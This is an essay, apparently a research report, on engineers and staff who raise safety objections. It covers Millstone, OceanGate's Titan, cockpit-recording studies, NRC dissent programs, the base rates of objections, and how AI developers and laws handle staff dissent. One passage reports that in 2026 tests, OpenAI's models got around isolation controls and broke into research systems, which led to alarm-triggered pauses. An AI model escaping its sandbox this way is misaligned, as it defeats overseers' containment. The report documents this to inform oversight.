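George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, complained to a regulator about a problem it had known of for years. In March 1992, he was ordering a part for the system that cooled the used-fuel pool at the Millstone 1 nuclear reactor in Connecticut. Used fuel rods must stay under water because they remain hot and highly radioactive.

Under federal guidelines, a plant of Millstone's age should normally have moved only a third of the reactor's rods into the pool at each refuelling. According to TIME's *Nuclear Warriors*, Millstone had been moving all of them since the early 1970s, sometimes 65 hours after shutdown instead of the required 250. Galatis found that the safety analysis covered 8 million BTUs of heat, while the plant was putting 23 million into the pool. The shortcut saved about two weeks per refuelling, worth roughly $7 million because replacement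 power cost the company $500,000 a day.

Galatis tried to settle the matter internally. He described the problem in a memo in June 1992, and the company did nothing for three months, until he filed an internal notice of violation. Over the next two years he wrote to a vice president, the head of the nuclear group and the company's president. Northeast brought in three consultants, who all eventually agreed with him. The third, a retired official of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), suggested that the company reward him. Managers set up two task forces and started moving the rods in stages, but they did not modify the cooling system.

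Eric DeBarba, a vice president, thought the consultants' calculations were too cautious. One consultant, Holtec, had calculated that the pool's water could reach 216°F if the main cooling failed. The pool had never boiled, and DeBarba believed there would be plenty of time to react if it started to heat up. He may have been right that the staff would have coped. But an uneventful history is weak evidence of what would happen after a cooling failure, and NASA's managers had trusted the O-rings for a similar reason.

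An NRC investigator first contacted Galatis four months after he took his case to the agency. The investigator then discussed the allegations with Northeast, a breach of confidentiality that the NRC called "inadvertent". Galatis also found records showing that NRC inspectors and headquarters staff had known about the full transfers since at least 1987.

In 1995 Northeast applied for a licence change that would make the practice legal. Galatis petitioned the NRC to refuse it. That October the agency told him that his petition fell outside the relevant rules, and two weeks later it granted the change. Northeast had to fix six serious problems to prepare the pool. Galatis had already raised most of them, but the company kept him off the team that worked on them.

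The NRC's inspector general was more receptive. In December 1995 he reported that Millstone had made improper transfers for 20 years and that NRC staff had known about the transfers without realizing these were against the rules. "The agency completely failed," he told TIME, which put the story on its cover in March 1996.

By the end of that month, all three Millstone reactors were out of service. One restarted in 1998 and another in 1999, but Millstone 1 never ran again. At $500,000 a day, keeping one reactor shut for a year would cost more than $180 million, so the shortcut seems to have been a bad financial decision even if it would never have caused an accident.

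TIME credited Galatis with keeping Millstone 1 shut. His part in keeping the other two reactors shut is less clear, because his complaint was about one pool and the NRC later found much wider problems at the site. The publicity probably made the agency look harder. Good evidence supports Galatis's claim that the plant was breaking the rules, but the evidence that he prevented an accident is much weaker.

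Northeast's treatment of its staff was one of the wider problems. According to a 1996 company document, 38% of employees did not trust managers enough to raise concerns willingly. About two dozen workers had said that the company fired or demoted them for raising concerns, and the NRC had fined the company in two of those cases. Before allowing the reactors to restart, the NRC required Northeast to let an independent team monitor how it handled employees' concerns.

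### The Titan complaint that nobody investigated

OceanGate, a company in Washington State, built a submersible called Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic. Most deep-diving craft have metal hulls, but Titan's was mainly carbon fibre. In January 2018 David Lochridge, the director of marine operations, inspected the vessel and reported 26 components that needed correction or further attention. He wanted the company to deal with them before anyone used the vessel in trials.

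According to the U.S. Coast Guard's investigation report (2025), Stockton Rush, the chief executive, met Lochridge and three others for two hours the next day and recorded the conversation. Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull. Rush said the company had hired Lochridge for his careful approach but that his view was now "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired Lochridge four days later.

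On 6 February Lochridge complained to OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, which also handles retaliation claims from maritime workers. OSHA had to decide whether OceanGate had fired him illegally. It had no submersible inspectors, and judging the hull was the Coast Guard's job. OSHA's investigator e-mailed a Coast Guard officer about the complaint on 26 February, but the message never arrived. Other e-mails from OSHA reached the same officer, and the Coast Guard's forensic examiners did not find out what had happened to this one.

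OceanGate sued Lochridge in June, accusing him of sharing confidential information with OSHA. The OSHA investigator saw the lawsuit as "a big red flag", because companies sometimes sue critics to wear them down with legal costs. Washington's law against such suits might have helped him, but the state's supreme court had struck it down in 2015, and the legislature did not replace it until 2021. The investigator had a large backlog and never began the investigation. In December Lochridge withdrew his OSHA complaint because he and his wife wanted the ordeal to end.

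More than 20 submersible professionals outside the company also objected, signing a letter in 2018 that urged Rush to follow the industry's safety practices. A copy reached him, and he called the chairman of the committee behind it to complain. The signatories understood the danger far better than OSHA did, but they had no power to stop a dive.

Titan imploded on 18 June 2023 on its way to the Titanic, killing Rush and four others. The Coast Guard's investigators concluded that proper follow-up on the 2018 complaint might have led OceanGate to comply with the rules or abandon its Titanic plans, according to The Maritime Executive's *USCG Finds Glaring Failures on Sub Titan* (2025).

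Going to regulators might not have stopped OceanGate. In 2017 an employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that carrying paying passengers would be illegal. By the reservist's account, Rush answered that he would register Titan in the Bahamas, work in international waters and, if necessary, "buy a congressman". Coast Guard officers had also stopped OceanGate from carrying paying passengers on an earlier submersible outside the terms of its permit, and the company responded by calling its passengers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists". The Coast Guard had little expertise in submersibles, and the NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) lists insufficient US regulation among the safety issues.

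On the other hand, the Coast Guard had legal grounds to act, because Titan belonged to an American company and never had the certificate it needed to carry even one paying passenger. An inspector who had read Lochridge's report in 2018 would have had five years to act on it. An order to stop would also have made it harder for Rush to attract the customers and investors the company depended on. It seems more likely than not that a determined effort would have ended the dives, though a single inspection or warning letter might have achieved very little.

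### An engineer who did stop a Titan expedition

Lochridge had objected to Titan's first hull, and the hull that imploded was its replacement. After test dives in 2019, OceanGate's director of engineering, Tony Nissen, saw data that suggested structural damage to the first hull and refused to approve that year's Titanic expedition. An inspection then found a large crack, and tests on land confirmed that the hull was unfit for deep dives. OceanGate fired Nissen and built a new hull.

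This is unusually good evidence that the danger was real. It is less certain that Nissen's refusal stopped the expedition. He testified that it did, and the Coast Guard accepted this, but the crack alone might have been enough. OceanGate told its customers that the reason was the loss of its support ship and did not mention the crack.

OceanGate had no one in Nissen's position when it used the second hull for its 2023 dives. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang as Titan neared the surface, and sensor data showed that the hull behaved differently afterwards. A director told a contractor who raised this and other worries that she had "a bad attitude", and OceanGate sent her home early. The last director of engineering left in early 2023 because he thought the company was compromising safety too much. Rush left the post vacant, and the Coast Guard concluded that this removed someone who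 might have blocked the 2023 dives.

A company can therefore get rid of an internal veto by leaving a job unfilled. Rush could not have done that to an outside inspector, which is a good argument for giving the right to stop work to someone the company does not employ.

### What the law does for the person who objects

In the United States, the legal protection for workers who report a danger depends on their industry, and OSHA handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 statutes. Two of the stronger statutes cover maritime and nuclear workers, who have 180 days to file a complaint. They must show that raising a concern contributed to the punishment, but not that it was the only reason. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway.

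This puts much of the burden of proof on the company. The general workplace-safety law protects employees less. They have 30 days to report retaliation, must show that the employer would not have punished them if they hadn't complained, and can't sue the employer themselves if OSHA declines to.

If OSHA finds in the employee's favour under one of the stronger laws, it can order the company to reinstate the employee and pay lost wages. Either side can then request a hearing before a Labor Department judge and appeal the judge's decision. A maritime worker who has waited 210 days without a final decision can take the case to federal court. Lochridge would have reached that point in September 2018, but by then he was already paying for another lawsuit.

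According to OSHA's statistics, the agency has for years ruled for the employee in only a few of every hundred cases it closes, while many more end in a settlement. Some complaints arrive late, fall outside the law or are mistaken, so not every case without a ruling for the employee is one in which OSHA overlooked retaliation. A settlement isn't necessarily a success for the employee. OSHA recorded Lochridge's case as "Settled Other", although nobody had investigated it and he had given up.

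Even a successful claim may not reduce the danger, because these laws compensate a person, usually long after the event, and the work can continue in the meantime. After the Titan disaster, OSHA began sending every maritime retaliation report to a Coast Guard mailbox that staff monitor around the clock. The investigators also recommended a formal agreement between the two agencies for cases where the Coast Guard must intervene while a complaint is still open. Both steps cost little and directly address what went wrong in 2018.

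Thakur did far better because he could use the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of what the government recovers. His share was 21%, according to his lawyers at Stein Mitchell. The government has recovered more than $60 billion under the law, according to Scientific American. Such rewards probably bring out some information that nobody would otherwise risk their career to provide. But the law covers a dangerous product only if the company also defrauded the government. Thakur could sue because government health programmes had bought Ranbaxy's pills, but Titan's passengers had paid for their own tickets.

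After the Challenger disaster, Allan McDonald told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol had first advised against the launch, and the company demoted him. Members of Congress found out and threatened to exclude Thiokol from future NASA contracts, according to the engineering site Hackaday. Thiokol responded by promoting him to vice president and putting him in charge of redesigning the boosters. Roger Boisjoly, who had also testified, resigned.

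The threat worked because Thiokol still depended on NASA's business as heavily as it had the night before the launch. But Congress stepped in only after seven people had died and the inquiry had drawn national attention. An engineer who objects before an accident, as Lochridge did, can't expect that kind of help.

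## How often staff speak up, are heard and are right

Nobody knows how often engineers' safety objections turn out to be right, because most organizations keep no record of objections that weren't followed by an accident. But researchers have counted parts of the process in aircraft cockpits, at a nuclear regulator and on company hotlines. The cockpit counts in particular cast doubt on the popular idea that disasters happen because people keep quiet.

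### Cockpit recordings

A cockpit voice recorder captures what a crew said before a crash, so researchers don't have to rely on what people remember or are willing to admit. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed transcripts from 172 accidents between 1962 and 2018, in which 11,001 people died. Research assistants read 14,128 turns of conversation between captains, first officers and flight engineers and marked each one in which someone raised a hazard or a worry. They then read the next three turns to see whether the others acted on the concern, agreed, disagreed or ignored it.

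Somebody in the crew spoke up in 170 of the 172 accidents, so total silence in the cockpit is very rarely the problem. One of the two exceptions was Air India 182, which a bomb destroyed.

The researchers counted any mention of a hazard, by the captain or a junior colleague, however late it came, so their finding does not mean that pilots object to nearly every dangerous decision. On United Airlines 173, the first officer's "We can't make anything" counted, although the engines were already flaming out for lack of fuel. Pilots who can see the danger usually mention it, but an engineer with doubts a week before a launch is in a very different position.

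Noort and colleagues contrast their result, the share of accidents with at least one warning, with earlier research in which people raised only about 44% of their concerns. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a co-pilot who voiced one concern out of ten would count as speaking up on the first but score 10% on the second.

The figures on how crews responded to concerns are harder to interpret. In 82 accidents the crew responded well to every concern, in three they responded badly once, and in 33 they repeatedly ignored or dismissed concerns. These groups cover only 118 of the 172 accidents, so they do not give a reliable overall rate. According to the paper's discussion, crews often ignored or rejected concerns. But the average response scored 0.89 on a scale where 0 means that the others ignored the concern, 1 that they agreed and 2 that they acted at once. Most concerns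 seem to have received a decent hearing, but this did not prevent the crashes.

Sometimes no response could have helped. The crew of SAS 751 quickly recognized that their engines were failing, but the engines had already taken in ice. Better listening might have saved Kalitta 808, which stalled after a flight engineer warned twice about low airspeed while the captain was looking for a strobe light.

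In the early 1980s airlines began to introduce crew resource management, which trains crews to raise concerns and captains to take them seriously. In accidents after that, crews responded better to concerns but raised fewer of them, mainly in countries where juniors defer less to their seniors. The drop may not mean that the training failed. Noort and colleagues suggest that a co-pilot whose captain heeds the first warning has no need to repeat it, and that flights saved by a heeded warning never enter the data. Because they studied only transcripts of accidents, they could not tell how often speaking up prevents one.

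### Near misses

Newer research includes flights that ended safely. Pandolfo, Reader and Gillespie (2025), in *Safety Listening in High‐Risk Situations*, studied 45 conversations before crashes and near misses. In one near miss in 2017, Air Canada 759 lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were standing. Its crew saw lights and asked the tower to confirm that they could land. The controller answered that there was no one else on the runway, which was true but did not explain the lights, and the crew accepted the answer. Then a United pilot said over the radio that the plane was heading for the taxiway, and the controller ordered it to go around.

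The United pilot was right, although the Air Canada crew might have pulled up in time anyway. The earlier exchange is more instructive because the controller heard the question and answered it politely, yet afterwards both sides shared the same mistake. Pandolfo and colleagues argue that good listening means engaging with what the other person has noticed. That can end in disagreement, because some concerns are mistaken. A senior colleague who goes along with a junior doctor's wrong diagnosis makes the patient less safe.

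*Safety listening* (Pandolfo, 2025), a doctoral thesis, covered 412 incidents in which someone had spoken up, so it cannot show how common speaking up is. It found that good listening helped teams regain an accurate picture of their situation, which made the incidents less severe. This is some of the best evidence that the response to a concern matters, but crews in a milder emergency also have more time to listen well, which could explain part of the link.

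### A regulator's record of its own dissenters

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which was slow to act on George Galatis's complaint about Millstone, has had a formal process for its own staff to dissent since about 1980. An employee can now file a "non-concurrence" against a draft or a "differing professional opinion" against a position the agency has adopted. A small panel reviews each differing opinion, and a senior manager decides the outcome.

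Staff seldom use either route. They filed 28 differing professional opinions in the decade after 2004, according to the NRC (2014), while the agency made hundreds or thousands of decisions a year. Staff use the two routes a combined total of about ten times a year at most, according to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026). Most disagreements end in a conversation with a supervisor, and nobody can measure how many there are. Harrison (2018), in an internal review titled *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, therefore warned against judging the process by the number of filings, which can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

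A count of the filings that changed a decision would be more useful, but the NRC's 2014 account gives only the number of completed cases, 24, and not how many were decided in the employee's favor. The closest thing to such a count is in the NRC's *Differing Professional Views or Opinions* (2002), for which a review panel read all 47 files since 1994 to find people who deserved recognition. The panel identified 13 people, six of whom had already received enough recognition. It recommended awards for two of the others because their objections had led to "changed and improved regulatory decisions".

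At least 4% of the filings changed a decision. The true figure is probably higher, because the panel was looking for people to reward and did not list every outcome. The panel, made up mostly of managers, found that 13 filings (28%) deserved recognition, which is a rough measure of how often it thought a formal objection had merit. The total number of filings is also uncertain, because an employee who appealed could have two files for one dispute.

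Some of the NRC's dissenters wanted the agency to be less strict. In 2017 its inspectors cited the Cooper nuclear plant in Nebraska for five violations. An NRC employee objected, and a panel agreed that the agency had lacked justification, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. The share of NRC dissenters who are right would therefore not measure how often warnings of danger are right.

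The agency has also surveyed its staff for decades. An internal study of reprisals, released with the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), brings the results together:

| Share of NRC staff who agreed | Earlier survey | 2015 survey |
|---|---|---|
| It is safe to speak up at the NRC | 45% (1998) | 77% |
| People can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% (2002) | 64% |

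Nearly all the improvement came before 2009. In 2015, about 15% of employees said they would not use the formal processes, and 82% of that group said this was because they feared the consequences.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000) reports interviews with 27 people who had used the program. Only nine thought the agency had directly addressed their issue, and 11 of the 21 with an opinion called the process ineffective. One case had been open for about nine years. A former employee complained that a member of his panel was in effect checking calculations that the member had done himself. Even so, 18 of the 27 said they would use the process again.

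The 2014 results were much more positive. All nine people who answered a survey said that managers had heard their views, and seven said the process had added value to the final decision. But the NRC had surveyed only the 12 filers who still worked there. This excluded people like the former employee from the 2000 audit, who said he would still have been at the agency if he had not filed.

In a survey of people who had filed non-concurrences, however, three-quarters of respondents said they had received poor performance reviews afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014). The inspector general had confirmed in 2010 that several employees' scores fell right after they filed, but could not show that filing was the reason.

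David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a persistent critic of the agency, obtained the reprisal study and concluded that many NRC staff were afraid to speak up. The study's most alarming figure came from a 2016 survey, in which 100% of those who had filed differing professional opinions reported negative consequences. But Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, pointed out that the figure may represent only one person. The surveys of all staff are much stronger evidence, and they suggest that fear has eased but not gone away.

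### Company hotlines

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, two business-school professors, studied the internal reporting systems of more than 900 public companies and summarized the results in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). An increase of one standard deviation in use, a typical gap between companies, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. Heavier use was not associated with more complaints to regulators.

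Companies that received more internal reports faced fewer lawsuits, even though serious problems should lead to more of both. This is mildly encouraging for managers who worry that inviting complaints will bring trouble. But the companies that used their internal reporting systems heavily were also older and more profitable, and those with weaker governance used them less, so well-run companies may get both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

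The study provides little evidence about engineers who oppose a launch or a restart. Its reports covered accounting, harassment and theft as well as workplace safety, and lawsuits are a poor measure of the immediate risk of an explosion at a plant. Stubben and Welch did not see the text of the reports, so they could not check how many were true.

### Overruled, and home safely

Two NASA flights that went ahead over objections and ended safely were prominent enough to leave a record. One was the shuttle Discovery's STS-121 mission. In June 2006, NASA administrator Michael Griffin overruled the agency's chief engineer and head of safety, who feared that more foam could come off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. Griffin argued that if this happened, the crew could wait on the space station for a rescue, so the flight mainly put the shuttle at risk. The two officials did not appeal, and Discovery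 landed safely in July.

Before four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II in April 2026, Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat shield expert, publicly argued that NASA did not understand a problem with the Orion capsule's heat shield well enough to put people aboard. The heat shield had lost chunks of charred material on an uncrewed flight in 2022. Camarda had left NASA by the time he made this criticism, so he was not strictly an internal dissenter. NASA kept the heat shield design for Artemis II but changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere, and the crew returned safely.

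It is tempting to conclude that the objectors were wrong. On STS-121, though, the two sides differed less about how likely the damage was than about whether NASA should risk losing a shuttle, and a landing can't settle that. It says little about the size of a risk either. Suppose an engineer thinks a flight has a 5% chance of disaster, a manager thinks 0.5%, and an observer considers them equally likely to be right. After a safe flight, the chance that the engineer is right becomes

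$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.5 \times 0.95 + 0.5 \times 0.995} \approx 0.49$$

After one safe flight, the observer's confidence in the engineer has fallen from 50% to 49%, because both of them expected the flight to succeed. It would take 48 safe flights in a row to bring it below 10%. A disaster on the first flight would have raised it to 91%. NASA's managers were far too reassured by the shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger.

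The heat shield's condition after the flight is better evidence. If the damage is close to what engineers predicted, that counts against a critic who said they did not understand the shield. Unexpected damage supports the critic, even if the crew is unharmed.

### A thousand decisions

An invented example shows why accident files give a misleading idea of how often dissenters are right. Suppose an organization makes 1,000 decisions, 20 of which would end in failure if it went ahead. Its engineers object to 16 of those 20 and to 49 of the 980 safe ones.

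| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers object | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Nobody objects | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The engineers object to 80% of the dangerous decisions and only 5% of the safe ones. Yet only 16 of their 65 objections, about a quarter, are right, because safe decisions far outnumber dangerous ones.

That doesn't mean that managers should ignore them. Suppose stopping always removes the danger, and let *p* be the share of objections that are right, *F* the cost of a failure and *D* the cost of a delay. Heeding an objection costs *D*, and overruling it costs *pF* on average, so heeding pays when

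$$F > \frac{D}{p} = \frac{65}{16}\,D \approx 4D$$

Stopping is worthwhile if a failure would do more than about four times as much harm as a delay. The ratio is usually far higher for a crewed launch or an oil well.

If managers overrule every objection, 20 failures follow, and investigators find that engineers had objected before 16 of them. The share of objections that were right is still about 25% (16 of 65). But accident files leave out the 49 false alarms, since no accident followed them, so a reader of the files could easily conclude that engineers are right about 80% of the time, which is actually the share of failures that followed an objection.

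If the managers had heeded every objection, there would have been only four failures, none with a warning on record, and an investigator might have blamed the staff for not speaking up. If they had heeded three-quarters of the objections about real dangers and three-quarters of the false alarms, there would have been eight failures, four of them after engineers' objections were ignored. The engineers are equally good in all three versions, and the files differ because the managers responded differently.

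The share of objections that are right also depends heavily on how common danger is. These figures are for the same engineers, with the same 80% and 5%, in three different organizations:

| Dangerous decisions per 1,000 | Objections that are right | Heeding pays if a failure costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3% | 32 delays |
| 20 | 25% | 4 delays |
| 100 | 64% | 1.6 delays |

As a company becomes safer, its dissenters will therefore be wrong more often, even if their judgement is as good as before. But when lives are at stake, an objection with a 3% chance of being right can still be worth a delay.

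### The cost of false alarms

In the example, heeding every objection causes 49 unnecessary delays. Real delays bring risks as well as financial costs. A postponed launch may run into a hurricane, and a crew waiting in orbit uses up supplies. After many unnecessary delays, managers may also pay less attention to the next warning.

An organization that wants its dissenters to be right most of the time may be asking for too few objections. Suppose it discourages weak objections, perhaps by holding false alarms against the people who raise them. The engineers then speak up only when they are fairly sure, and object to eight of the dangerous decisions and five of the safe ones. The share of their objections that are right rises to 62%, but 12 dangerous decisions go ahead unopposed instead of four. If a failure does as much harm as 100 delays, the total harm rises from the equivalent of 465 delays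 to 1,213. The stricter standard is better only if a failure does less harm than 6.5 delays.

A better remedy is to make each objection easier to check. The NRC began trying this in March 2026, after Congress and the White House pressed it to work faster. A non-concurrence historically took 59 business days, and the agency now aims for 11 to 15. The target for a differing professional opinion was 135 business days, which the NRC did not always meet, and is now 11 to 21. A new screening tool ranks each objection by its importance for safety, and the staff who review it work on nothing else until they finish. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, told Nuclear News that many of the issues "are not all that safety significant". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) had also recommended faster decisions and responses proportionate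 to the safety issue.

Faster reviews should also help dissenters, since some at the NRC had waited years for an answer. The agency's first two trials of faster reviews took 7.5 business days on average, but two cases are too few to show whether the reviews were as thorough as slower ones. Some questions require new tests. NASA, for example, spent about a month on tests to answer questions about a broken valve before STS-119.

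The screening is the riskier part because it requires judging how serious a danger is before anyone has examined it properly. NASA had accepted foam loss as harmless before Columbia's last flight, so a tool that relied on that judgement would have given a low rank to the request to photograph the wing.

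## What AI company staff can do when they object

The leading AI developers test a major new model for dangerous abilities before release and then hold a formal review. A worried employee therefore usually knows which decision to try to change. The Challenger engineers also knew this, but most of the people who worried about Texas City did not. NASA's engineers can answer "no-go" for the record at such a review, but none of the safety policies published by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gives staff a veto.

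### Who recommends and who decides

OpenAI describes its process in the most detail. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, staff test a new model for abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and send the results to a Safety Advisory Group. If the group finds the model has crossed a danger threshold, it reviews a second report, which covers the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. These rules date from 2025, and the company was still using the framework in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced OpenAI's first model with "Critical" hacking abilities.

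OpenAI's executives also appoint the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. The executives can decide without the group, which explicitly has no power to "filibuster". On paper, the group's members can't stop a release just by sticking to their advice, the way Thiokol could have stopped the Challenger launch.

The board can reverse a release decision, so the chief executive does not have the final say. Employees may also ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. This could be useful because an engineer who reads the summary can see whether a concern was dropped along the way, as Thiokol's was.

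Google DeepMind reveals less. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a danger threshold normally goes to outside users only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The framework does not name that body. It is probably the Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) says approves the company's model releases. The framework's governance section is one paragraph long, and an outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called it "thin".

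Google DeepMind requires this approval before it releases a model with abilities that criminals could misuse to outsiders, but not before it uses the model internally or develops it further. An employee who thinks the company should stop training such a model must raise that objection outside this approval process.

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), revised in July, as voluntary. The 2025 version left release decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. The changes that Anthropic (2026) listed up to May do not transfer those decisions to a staff body, but they do give more power to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in the company that elects some of its directors. Since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, and it approves the choice of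 reviewers.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic has since weakened that promise, though it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it. Dissenters, who could point to the policy's text in 2023, will now more often have to persuade executives that pausing is wise.

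| | Who recommends | Who decides on release | Check on the decision | How staff report a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designee | Board can reverse it | Raising Concerns Policy, open to any employee |
| Google DeepMind | Not specified | Unnamed body, probably the Launch Review forum | Not specified | No channel in the framework |
| Anthropic | Staff, in written reports (2025 version) | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 version) | Trust can request outside review of risk reports | Separate policy on breaches and retaliation, which also allows informal inquiries |

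OpenAI's advisers lack the separate funding and managers that protect NASA's technical authorities. Outsiders also find it hard to tell how much staff support the advisers have. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but the company said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute matters because the quality of a review depends on the people who prepare the evidence for it. OceanGate left an engineering post vacant, which removed a possible obstacle to its last dives.

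### An alarm that pauses the work

OpenAI now has one rule that comes close to stop-work authority. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during cybersecurity tests in 2026, the company's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then expanded its automated monitoring. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

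The rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. It also gives teams a specific trigger for stopping, which BP's supervisors lacked when pressure kept returning in the Macondo well. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, which is a substantial commitment. But an engineer's doubt does not trigger the rule without an alarm from the monitors. The rule also covers only training, testing and use of the models, and does not change how the company decides whether to release one.

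### What the law protects

No US regulator has to approve an AI model before its release. Frances Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market by finding Merrell's evidence incomplete, but an American official who receives a warning about an AI model must look for a law that the company is breaking. There was little to find in 2025, because safety tests, audits and incident reports were mostly voluntary in the United States, as Bullock and Arnold noted in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025).

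California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also protects employees from retaliation, but only if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but the act does not protect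 a leak to a newspaper. If an employee sues over retaliation, much of the burden of proof falls on the company, as it does for nuclear and maritime workers.

A programmer who works on a product and happens to see falsified test results may fall outside this definition. California's general whistleblower law should still protect that programmer for reporting a violation of SB 53. That law covers any employee who reports lawbreaking, though it doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal.

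Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, send them monthly updates and pass their reports to directors at least every quarter. This helps objections reach directors, but a company can release a model before the next quarterly report.

### Broken promises that break no law

Under California's SB 53, a large developer now breaks the law if it violates its published framework. But the company chooses what to put in that framework. OpenAI designates a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, as the one that meets its legal obligations, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also has a separate framework for complying with SB 53.

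Suppose OpenAI weakened a safeguard because a rival had released a similar model without one. The Preparedness Framework allows this only if the company publicly acknowledges the change and keeps its protections stronger than the rival's. The legal document contains no such conditions. An employee who saw the company make the change without acknowledging it would have evidence that it broke a promise, but perhaps not that it broke the law. The company could also amend the legal document, as long as it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

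Before SB 53, some employees tried to treat broken promises as securities fraud. In 2024, OpenAI staff complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, arguing in part that the company's failure to keep public safety commitments misled investors. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that if a company had made no promises, its staff would have no fraud to report even if it built something dangerous.

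A bipartisan group of senators introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if the company had broken no law, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive that protection. According to Bullock and Arnold, it would probably not protect warnings about highly speculative harms or disclosures to the press. Wilson and colleagues support the bill, but their ideal law would also cover violations of a company's public commitments, which the bill does not fully cover. This addition seems sensible because a safety commitment is most useful before anyone can show a specific danger.

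In Europe, staff can report breaches of the EU AI Act to the European Commission's AI Office, which opened an anonymous online channel in November 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to such reports. It covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It can also protect people who go to the press, for example if they reported the breach and nobody acted, or if the danger is imminent.

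The EU doesn't approve models before release either, although the Commission can now demand that a company restrict or withdraw one. Each EU country enforces the protections through its own law, so it's unclear how much any of this would help a researcher in San Francisco with an American contract.

American aviation workers can refuse work that they reasonably believe violates safety rules, but AI staff have no comparable right in federal law. Even good laws can work too slowly. OSHA took nearly four years to investigate a retaliation complaint from John Barnett, a Boeing employee, according to Wilson and colleagues, and an AI company may replace its models several times in that period.

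Fear probably silences more people than the text of the law does. In an anonymous survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A court would find such consequences hard to identify under any statute. Another employee knew of no government channel. These are only a few selected answers.

### Leaving, or threatening to

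AI staff have power even without whistleblower law because they are hard to replace. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. California also refuses to enforce most contracts that bar people from joining a competitor. An O-ring specialist in Utah in 1986 probably had far fewer potential employers.

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who dislike what an organization is doing can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. He argued that a believable threat to leave makes voice more effective. But the people who care most about a problem are often the first to go, leaving fewer people to push for change. Loyalty can help by keeping them there long enough to try.

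Hirschman also saw a danger in staying too long. Some American officials privately opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to expect the objections, gave the dissenters a polite hearing and carried on. An AI company could treat a safety team the same way, and the team might mistake regular meetings for influence.

One resignation usually has little effect on an AI company, but a whole team threatening to resign could stop a project. Leaving can backfire if the person joins a rival that takes fewer precautions, or if a more compliant colleague takes over the work. Explaining a resignation publicly has also been risky, as the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements showed.

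### When a boss needs willing staff

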